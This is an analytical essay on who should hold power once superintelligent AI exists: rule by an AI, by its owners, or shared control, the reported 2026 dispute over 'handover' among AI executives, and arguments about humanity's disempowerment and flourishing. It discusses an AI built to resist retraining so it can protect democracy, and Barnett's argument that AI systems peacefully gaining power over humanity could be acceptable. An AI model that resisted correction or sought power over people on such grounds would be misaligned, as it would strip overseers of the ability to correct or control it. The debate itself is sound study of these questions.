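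Outside the scenario, a ruler may not be kind. Rule by an AI's owners goes well only if the AI reliably obeys them and they are kind and stay kind. If the first has a 90 per cent chance and the second a 50 per cent chance, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent. Rule by an AI goes well as long as the AI really cares about people, so it would be more likely to go well if the chance of that were above 45 per cent.

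Nobody knows the real numbers, and they could favour either side. It may be much easier to build an AI that follows instructions than one that can be trusted with all of human life. We also know a lot about how people behave and almost nothing about how a superintelligence would. But people who would launch a coup are probably less kind than average. The calculation still shows that putting people in charge of an AI adds the risk of bad rulers without removing the risk of a bad AI.

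It may be impossible to undo any of the three arrangements, even if the ruler is willing. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, describe theories on which humanity could pass a threshold in handing over decisions, beyond which people might no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to take them back. However, owners who decided after two hundred years to restore democracy could ask the AI to teach people how to govern. This would take time, but it seems quite possible if the owners really wanted to.

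A farmer who isn't one of the AI's owners would have no more say under their rule than under rule by the AI itself. She might also find it more insulting to be ruled by people no wiser than herself. Some people would still prefer the owners because human beings would then be choosing humanity's direction, but the farmer has little reason to prefer them unless she expects to become an owner or thinks human rulers are less likely to go wrong.

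### Power for the AI or for whoever commands it

The comparison leads to a dilemma for anyone who wants to avoid both kinds of rule:

1. A superintelligence could defeat any opposition, including armies and governments.
2. Either some people can command it or nobody can.
3. If some people can command it, they have power over everyone else.
4. If nobody can command it, the AI has power over everyone.
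5. So once a superintelligence exists, people live under the power of the AI or of those who command it.

An online essay, *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026), focuses on the people in the third premise. It assumes that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) is aligned and obeys its controllers. The essay imagines that DARPA, an American military research agency, builds the first one, and that the head of the project decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the AI defeats the army. If Congress orders the agency to hand over the AI, the agency refuses. The essay argues that democracy would survive only if whoever controls the AI allowed it to, even if a democracy had built the AI.

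The third premise leaves out the removable case, in which the people who command the AI are everyone acting together. They would have nobody else to hold power over, though a majority could still mistreat a minority. The essay claims only that such shared control won't happen by default, not that it is impossible. Before everyone can share control of the AI, the people who build and train it have to give up exclusive control.

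Some readers doubt that the people who build such an AI would use it to take power. One argues that taking over the country isn't in DARPA's culture, that officials would probably step in first, and that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, didn't take over. When the essay's author replied that DARPA was only an example, the reader said the same points applied to most organisations likely to build such an AI.

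The comparison with Oppenheimer is less reassuring than it sounds, because a superintelligence might not need soldiers or crews. Oppenheimer couldn't have used the bombs without the soldiers who guarded them and the crews who flew the planes, and those people took orders from the government. The same reader also worries about the builders handing their AI over to the American government, because more than 95 per cent of the world's population is not American. Those people would be in something like the owned case, with American voters among the owners.

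One of the essay's two solutions is an AI that protects liberal democracy by itself and refuses any order that would violate people's civil liberties. The law might require developers to train their AI this way and open the training to public audit, while the developers were still too weak to resist oversight. But the AI would have to resist later attempts to change this part of its aims, or a would-be dictator could retrain it. That resistance would also prevent its designers from fixing a mistake they had made.

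Such an AI falls between the base case and the removable case. People could vote on taxes, wars and hospitals, and the AI would respect the results. But it would have the final say on whether to keep elections, and would overrule even a large majority that voted to abolish them. Many constitutions also prevent a majority from removing some rights, but people interpret constitutions and can replace them as a last resort.

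The essay also warns that protecting democracy forever could rule out better forms of government that nobody has thought of yet. The AI could reduce this problem by protecting people's ability to change their institutions peacefully, instead of protecting particular institutions. It would still have to decide which changes were peaceful and fair.

Several readers doubt that this solution would work. One says that democracy would mean very little alongside a superintelligence, which could manipulate public opinion to get any result it wanted without breaking a law. Others reply that an aligned AI would choose not to, and that several AI systems could police one another for manipulation. Another reader asks why anyone would bind a benevolent superintelligence with rules. This reader argues that we need rules for human officials because we don't fully trust them, but that rules always give bad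 results in some cases, and a wise enough ruler could make the right exceptions. This is a good argument in the base case, where trust is never misplaced, but in real life people would need the rules to find out whether the ruler deserved their trust.

Another suggestion is to first build an obedient AI that does research, keep it inside the laboratory, and order it to design the AI that protects democracy. One reply was that this moves the problem to the research AI, which people would also have to trust. They would have to trust whoever gave it orders too.

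Instead of enforcing democracy, an AI could take the more modest role of refusing to help anyone seize power. It wouldn't have to take power itself, just as a soldier who won't fire on a crowd doesn't become the country's ruler. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants its AI model to behave, compares Claude to such a soldier. It says that people seizing power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse.

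This weakens the dilemma, because an AI can disobey its commanders on some matters without ruling over anyone. But human soldiers decide separately, while a million copies of one model would probably all decide the same way, and every copy would share any blind spot or secret loyalty. If machines did nearly all the work of government, they could veto what it did by all refusing at once. Refusal also protects people only if a would-be dictator can't retrain the model, so more than a few people would have to control training.

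### Giving powerful AI to many people

The essay's other way out is for AI to improve slowly while many people control it. This requires that people distribute control widely at every step, and that each new generation of AI is too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous generation.

Suppose a thousand organisations each have a system with a strength of 1, and one of them builds a system with a strength of 50. The others can still stop it by acting together, but they couldn't if its strength were 5,000. This assumes that strengths add up, which may be too optimistic, since a thousand chess beginners working together still lose to a grandmaster. The others would also have to notice the danger and agree on what to do.

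According to the essay, neither condition is likely to hold. The most capable systems need supercomputers, each generation costs more, and companies have strong reasons to keep control of what they build. Companies also want to use AI to speed up AI research, which would make sudden jumps more likely.

Distribution has its own dangers even if it works. Suppose each holder of a powerful system has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, whether by malice or by accident. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 1 per cent with ten independent holders and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Good defences, which other people's AI systems could help provide, would lower these figures. But a defence against a pandemic has to work every time, and the essay concludes that wide distribution is probably not worth the added risk.

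The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes another drawback in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 podcast interview. He says many problems become easier if one group is in charge, because it needn't worry about a more ruthless competitor and can keep AI from making decisions in some parts of life. The drawback is that a particular group of people makes the decisions. If power is spread out, he says, nobody makes them, and competition pushes everyone to hand more and more to AI until people can no longer compete. He says that none of the options are good and that all of them "sound terrifying."

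Mowshowitz thinks people usually choose between these dangers according to which one they understand. Those with a vivid sense of what dictators do will choose distributing AI widely, without noticing that this rules out every solution to the problem of competition. Perfect alignment wouldn't solve that problem, because superintelligences that each obeyed their own users would still compete for resources.

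People who want to avoid both dangers could share control of an AI instead of giving everyone a copy. For example, twenty countries might jointly run the most powerful system and require fifteen of them to approve any change to its aims. This would weaken competition, and no single leader could take over. But fifteen governments could still conspire against their citizens, and slow negotiations might leave a dangerous mistake uncorrected. The arrangement would count as the removable case only if ordinary people could replace those governments.

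### The dispute of November 2026

AI executives have worried publicly about both kinds of rule for years. *The Enlightened Absolutists* quotes a 2017 email in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk, their OpenAI co-founder, that it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that he was terrified of "AI-enabled authoritarianism", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He named AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of an AI company.

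Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told an interviewer that people should "deeply control the future" and worried that a few powerful companies might control AI instead, TechRadar reported in August in *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. In September he warned against both losing control of AI and concentrating it in a few hands, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

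The argument that became public in November was mainly about rule by AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the issue in a lecture at Harvard in October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. He thinks people share this view because they believe the change is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. Ball published a version of the lecture on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

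Some people think handing power to an AI could be good. Scott Alexander, for example, suggests asking a fully aligned AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit", which is very close to the base case. Teslo criticises his defence of handover.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Earlier that month, Altman had said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their agency is "a terrible sales pitch".

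Three days after Wang's post, Mills reported for Axios that these executives were pushing back against support for handover inside Anthropic. According to unnamed people familiar with the company's discussions, the employees who favoured a safe handover argued that it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse to give an AI control once it could demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer.

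The comparison with cars has the same weakness as the one between the Minds and an airline pilot, because the passengers still choose the destination. Voters can also ban the cars if they prove dangerous. So the statistics are a reason to delegate a task, but not to give up the power to take it back. It is unclear from the employees' reported view whether the handover would be reversible.

The article also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that summed up the future the company hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". This phrase is ambiguous too. "Ruled by god" sounds like the base case, but "in a box" suggests that someone outside the box controls the AI.

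Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that greater efficiency or security would never justify sacrificing "legitimacy or self-determination" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). According to Castro, he compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-government. He wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

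Amodei also distinguished governing from doing particular jobs. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he thought handing governance to AI was "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He thought society might need to slow some of this down so that people could adapt to losing their jobs. He also thought it might need to limit AI building its own successors, and didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to do that entirely by itself.

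The Straits Times notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. In February he said that where lives or safety were at stake, people would really want to "turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and order humans around. Mills also cites Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which considers an economy where AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people.

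Most of these remarks are compatible with the line Amodei drew in November, because an AI can run a laboratory or an operating theatre without governing a country. Distributing resources is closer to governing, since an AI that decides what everyone gets is doing much of what governments do. However, Amodei suggested that human values might ultimately determine the AI's judgements, and he presented the idea as one possibility among several. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

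Amodei accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

The two companies' leaders seem to agree more than the quarrel suggests. According to Castro, Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, the same words Amodei used. Both men say publicly that they want an AI that people can overrule, which rules out the base case. The reported disagreement is between Anthropic's critics and some of its employees, whose views are reported through anonymous sources.

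The companies' documents differ more in emphasis. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic considers giving AI systems power that people can't take back a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution, and wants to avoid it for now where possible. The constitution doesn't support handing over power, but it leaves the question open for later.

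OpenAI presents human control as a permanent aim. In its statement of 30 November, Altman and Brockman say that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and ensure that people keep control of the future. They also argue that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same.

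They propose limiting how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. This is a sensible place to start, since nobody can correct an AI without knowing what it has done.

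The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a required demonstration of safety would be a limit if someone outside the companies could enforce it. Without outside enforcement, the companies would judge for themselves whether they had kept humanity in control.

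In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Lovely argues that no public has voted on whether to build machines that could replace most human labour, and that a democratic process would have to begin with that question. Companies that consult people about how an AI should behave still decide what to do with the answers.

In September a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He answered that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company, but that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, which would be "the work of years". Lovely notes that Amodei also thinks AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, a company could control such a system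 for years before any group of governments is ready to share control.

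## Whether a satisfied but powerless humanity has lost its future

An existential catastrophe doesn't have to hurt anyone alive at the time, so the base case could be one even though everyone in it gets what they most deeply want. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Under the second part of this definition, a future can count as a catastrophe because of what it lacks.

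In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could mean a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

Both definitions use "humanity" broadly. Bostrom's includes any intelligent life descended from life on Earth. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that Ord doesn't think only humans count. His definition allows for the value of animals and of our successors. So under either definition, a future isn't catastrophic merely because humans no longer run it.

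The base case is clearly not a dystopia of Ord's kind, but it might be what Bostrom calls a "flawed realization". In a flawed realization, humanity develops nearly all the technology it ever could, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". A flaw is irremediable if nobody can feasibly fix it, and dismal if it leaves the future with only a small part of the value it could have had. In one of Bostrom's examples, the future has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient.

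### Two meanings of "potential"

If humanity's potential means its own power to shape the future, the base case is an existential catastrophe, because people have permanently lost their influence over civilisation's direction. The removable case is not a catastrophe in this sense, because people keep that influence.

Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who comes close to this reading. Adams describes humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge and for a more just society. He thinks the shape of human history matters apart from how well people live at any one time. If so, a history in which people hand the project to an AI halfway through could be missing something, even if everyone afterwards lives well.

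Potential could instead mean how good the future can be, whoever brings it about. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers measuring this by the best future still possible, or by the future's expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by how likely they are.

The value of the best future still possible can differ greatly from the expected value of the future. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has about a 1 per cent chance of ever being overthrown. Suppose a free future would be worth 100 and a lasting dictatorship 1. The best possible future is still worth 100, but the expected value is only 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. Greaves prefers expected value, because a small chance of escape doesn't stop such a dictatorship from being a catastrophe.

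In the base case, people's wants can change even though the AI's aims never do. If people might one day want the best possible future, the AI might give it to them, so that future is still possible. The expected value of the future depends on how likely they are to want it. If they would probably settle for something far less valuable, then even though nobody is unhappy, the base case is an existential catastrophe by this measure.

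Greaves also describes a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, while its subjects go on hoping to overthrow it. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens when the dictators take over, not when people later discover it. By the same reasoning, if losing control is a catastrophe, then in the deceived case it happens when the AI takes charge, even if voters don't find out for a thousand years.

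Bostrom's example closest to the base case is a fully reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, he says, they might choose a future that looked best at the time but was dismally flawed. An AI that worked out people's deepest wants would avoid many foolish choices, but what people most deeply want may still not be what is best.

### A good life on a tiny share of the universe

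*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, describes a future in which people live very well but AI systems keep almost everything. The essay considers this a likely result of building human-level AI soon. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will eventually have an overwhelming advantage over humanity.
2. They will probably care about people at least slightly, because developers train them on human writing and may partly succeed in aligning them.
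3. A superintelligence can give people excellent lives very cheaply.
4. Matter is finite, and AI systems that care only slightly about people will keep nearly all of it for their own purposes.
5. So people will live very well, but on a tiny share of what humanity could have had.

The essay illustrates the second premise with a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us probably wouldn't let it die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. The AI systems would also have no reason to treat people badly. Farm animals suffer because people get something out of them, but a superintelligence would have no use for human labour.

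A civilisation starting from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, people who kept only the Sun would have one star out of 4 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

The essay argues that the amount of matter people have limits how much thinking they can ever do, though a small share may sound like plenty for people who are happy where they are. People with a small share could not become as intelligent as the ruling AI systems, even if they wanted to. In the very distant future, when the stars have burned out and energy is scarce, they would also have to live shorter lives or be fewer in number.

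The essay's future therefore fully satisfies people only if their deepest wants are modest. In the base case, the AI has no competing projects of its own, so it would use as many galaxies as people's desires required.

The essay also uses "disempowerment" differently from Teslo, who objects that people no longer steer their civilisation. It assumes that a superintelligence will govern humanity's future even if alignment succeeds completely, and it counts the resources humanity doesn't get as the loss. By that standard, people in the base case could have lost nothing, since the whole reachable universe is at their service, while people who could remove their AI but had only one star because others had claimed the rest would have lost nearly everything.

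For the same reason, the essay favours waiting. Humanity could receive its small share within ten years, or spend a thousand years building AI carefully and keep far more. Bostrom likewise calls a delay of several million years brief compared with what is at stake. But people alive today might die of diseases that an earlier AI would have cured. The essay accepts this as one of the few valid arguments for haste, but gives it little weight.

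One reader objected that people would survive without power only if AI systems cared about them by just the right amount. If the systems cared a little less, they would let people die out, and if they cared a little more, they would share power. Another reader compared the sunlight Earth needs to a few dollars of a billionaire's fortune, which the billionaire could easily give you but doesn't.

The essay's author replied that humanity as a whole is much harder to overlook than one stranger, and that a superintelligence would have the resources to preserve it. Another reader pointed out that people already spend money on endangered species. These replies make it more plausible that humanity would survive, but not necessarily that anyone alive now would. The author accepts that a stingy enough superintelligence could let everyone die and later rebuild humanity from genetic data and internet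 archives.

### Surviving and flourishing

An AI that devoted the whole universe to human desires might still waste most of it, because people might not want very much. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes surviving (avoiding a near-total loss of value this century) from flourishing (how good the future is if we survive). He thinks people concerned about the long-term future have paid too little attention to flourishing.

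Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and, if it survives, can expect a future 10 per cent as good as the best it could feasibly achieve. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. Eliminating every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90 = 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. He is less sure that anyone can do much to improve flourishing, and he regards this as the strongest objection to his view.

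MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive. But the base case seems closer to his worry about flourishing, because it may contain a lot of value and still fall far short of how good the future could be.

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill develop this worry in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most people would be delighted to live there.

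But Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether such a future would be "mostly great", meaning at least half as good as the best feasible one. They count a future as less than half as good as the best one if a coin toss between the best one and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. They aren't recommending the coin toss, since it may be wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

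A common-sense utopia might fail this test simply because it is small. A galaxy full of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more than a single solar system of them. But existing people might never want to add people elsewhere, because it wouldn't make their own lives better.

People could also be wrong about what well-being is. If only pleasure matters, a future of hard-won achievements might waste resources that could have produced far more happiness. But if achievement and friendship also matter, a future full of blissful machines might be nearly worthless. An AI that gave people what they wanted could produce either future, depending on their tastes.

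### How one flaw can cost most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors. For example, we could score a future from 0 to 1 on happiness, freedom, variety, its treatment of animals and its treatment of digital minds, then multiply the scores.

| Scores on the five factors | Average score | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
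| Four at 1 and one at 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| All 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| All 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

If a future's value is the product of five scores between 0 and 1, a future that does fairly well on all five achieves only a third of the possible value. If one score is 0.1, the total can't exceed 0.1, even if the others are perfect. If each score were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the expected value would be (½)<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 per cent.

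Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person's life. Someone may have money, friends and a good job, but severe chronic pain can make their life much worse.

Multiplication is convincing for some factors. If the value of a future is the number of lives times how good each one is, a low enough value for either makes the total low. Multiplication is less convincing when a billion people live wonderful lives but mistreat their animals. The people's happiness still has value, so it seems more natural to subtract the animals' suffering from the total. Subtracting could rate the future higher than multiplying would, but it could also rate it lower, because subtraction can give a total below zero and multiplying these scores can't.

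### Contented people and lasting mistakes

For most of history since farming began, societies have accepted slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that these wrongs were often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. They think most people today are also living through a moral catastrophe, partly because farming makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year.

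The full-satisfaction scenario gives some protection against such mistakes because the AI serves everyone. Such an AI built in 1700 would have served enslaved people as well as their owners. The scenario gives much less protection to beings the AI doesn't count as people.

Farm animals might do well anyway, since the AI could make meat without them. Digital minds are a harder case. Suppose people want artificial companions, and the AI gives each person a thousand over a lifetime. The companions are conscious and want to keep living, but their owners get bored and have them switched off. If the AI counts only the owners' desires, everyone it serves is satisfied, even though the companions may greatly outnumber the owners.

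This could last forever, because children who grew up with such companions might see nothing wrong with the practice, and contented people have little reason to question how they live. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that they are all highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre" circumstances.

An AI that followed idealised desires might do better, because many owners would change their minds if they understood what the companions felt. But others might understand and still not care.

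The power to remove the AI would help less than one might expect. In both the removable case and the base case, a campaigner for the companions would have to persuade other people. In the removable case, those people would then have to change the AI's orders, while in the base case the AI would protect the companions once people deeply wanted it to. People in the base case can't change the rule that the AI serves their wants. If most people kept wanting disposable companions, an AI that cared about every conscious being might end the practice, but it would then disappoint the people it was supposed to satisfy.

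MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia" rather than a particular ideal future. Viatopia is a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Many moral views can flourish there, many futures remain open, and people make major decisions after careful reflection. The removable case is closer to viatopia than the base case is, but only if people keep reflecting once they have everything they want.

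### Objections to the argument about flourishing

Mostly great futures can be a small share of the possible futures and still be likely. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. If people in the base case deeply wanted to do what was best, they would have a superintelligence to help them find out what that was. The danger of missing a mostly great future is greatest if they mostly want comfort.

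*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, an online review, calls the main argument "surprisingly robust" but criticises the series for speculating too much about how the future will go. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a related objection, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that we can't know today what people will discover tomorrow, so we can't rank possible futures in advance. This is a good reason to distrust a figure like 10 per cent. But it also supports MacAskill's advice to keep options open, since he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like.

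Much of the argument assumes that twenty times as many happy lives are twenty times as valuable, which some people find hard to accept. On this assumption, a 10 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia twenty times the ordinary size is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 ordinary ones. That chance would be better than a certain, ordinary-sized utopia, even with a 90 per cent risk of extinction. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that a small, happy future loses most of the possible value. They would then need another way to value large populations, and the alternatives also have awkward implications.

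Another reply is that people are entitled to use what they have in ways that aren't ideal. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a kind and law-abiding group whose members spend their spare money making paperclips. Their money could do much more good, but most liberals would leave them alone, as they would a stamp collector. By the same reasoning, people who leave most galaxies empty treat nobody unjustly, and it seems strange to class their future with extinction.

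Carlsmith doesn't extend this tolerance to cruelty. He thinks that people may not abuse digital minds on their own computers, just as parents may not abuse their children at home. His view therefore offers some defence of the empty galaxies but not of the disposable companions. It is also a view about how we should treat people who use their resources badly, so one can accept it and still think that these people's future is much worse than it could have been.

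### Grading the same lives differently

In 2022, the AI researcher Nate Soares worked with Rob Bensinger on a scale for grading futures. A "Strong Utopia" achieves at least 95 per cent of the future's potential value. A "Weak Utopia" achieves less, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations. A "Pretty Good" future is at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. Two "Meh" grades cover lesser futures that are still no worse than an empty universe, one for those with a lot of conscious experience and one for those with little or none. The two lowest grades are dystopias, which are worse than an empty universe.

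Suppose that people around one star get everything they most deeply want. The grade then depends almost entirely on what happens everywhere else.

| What happens in the rest of the reachable universe | Likely grade |
|---|---|
| Nothing | One of the "Meh" grades |
| Unconscious machines carry out projects of no value | One of the "Meh" grades |
| Other minds live about as well as a fairly happy person in 2022 | Pretty Good |
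| Other minds live the best kind of merely human lives | Weak Utopia |
| Many new kinds of mind achieve nearly all the possible value | Strong Utopia |

The people around that star could lead exactly the same lives in every row, so someone who cares mainly about how well existing people live will find it ridiculous to call the first row "Meh". Someone who cares about the whole universe will find it just as strange to ignore everything beyond that star.

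The scale also has no separate grade for who is in charge. Soares thought an aligned superintelligence might set up some guardrails and hand many choices about the future back to people. But a future in which the AI kept those choices could earn the same grade if it turned out equally well.

### Whether a peaceful loss of power could be good

If other minds can make a future valuable, perhaps humanity doesn't need to stay in control. Matthew Barnett made this argument in January 2025, in response to the paper on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues. He compares humanity to the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Few of us now regret that aristocrats lost much of their relative power. Many of them didn't become worse off, and most other people became much better off.

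Barnett argues that AI systems with their own goals could similarly grow more powerful while trading peacefully with humans, to the benefit of both. The AI systems might also be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. He says this depends on whether a mind is sentient, and some AI systems may be. We think it is good for children to grow up and pursue their own goals, and he thinks we should view AI systems the same way if they pursue theirs peacefully and lawfully.

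Barnett had drawn a related distinction in 2024, when he criticised the paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* for using "disempowerment" too vaguely. The term could describe, for example, a future in which humans receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but have a high standard of living. Barnett considered that outcome acceptable and more or less what AI would bring by default.

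Ian Turner asked what humans would have to trade if machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they could still own land, businesses and investments, and live on them as retired people live on their savings. Turner replied that if AI systems earned higher returns on their capital than humans did, they would eventually own nearly all capital.

Both could be right. Suppose humans start with 99 per cent of all wealth and it grows by 4 per cent a year, while AI systems start with 1 per cent and theirs grows by 6 per cent. After about 241 years, the AI systems own more than half. By then human wealth has grown more than 12,000-fold, so people are far richer even though their share has roughly halved. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could avoid falling behind by having superhuman AI invest for them. This would work only if those AI systems served their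 owners' interests.

Wealth is useful only if its owners can keep it. Barnett points out that any one person is helpless against the rest of society but doesn't live in fear, because the law protects individuals. Turner asks whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. Humans have an advantage over chimpanzees because they can write laws before AI systems become more powerful than them. But those laws would protect people only if the AI systems later chose to obey them, and the systems might lose their reasons to obey once they no longer needed human cooperation.

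The history of the aristocracy is also less comforting than Barnett suggests. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned all the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. Their descendants in modern democracies can also vote like everyone else and help remove a government they dislike, a power that people in the base case lose.

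The biggest uncertainty is whether AI systems would be conscious, as the industrial workers who gained from the aristocracy's decline certainly were. Bostrom describes a future in which unconscious machines replace biological minds and create enormous wealth that nobody is there to enjoy. If AI systems were unconscious, humanity would be giving up power without anyone gaining from it.

Even if AI systems are conscious, Barnett's argument gives little support to the base case, because he defends a future in which they pursue their own goals, while the AI in the base case exists only to satisfy people. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the view that owning a being with moral status is wrong even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. Nobody owns the AI in the base case or can give it orders. But if it is a moral patient, people who share Barnett's concern for AI systems might object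 that humans designed it to have no life of its own.
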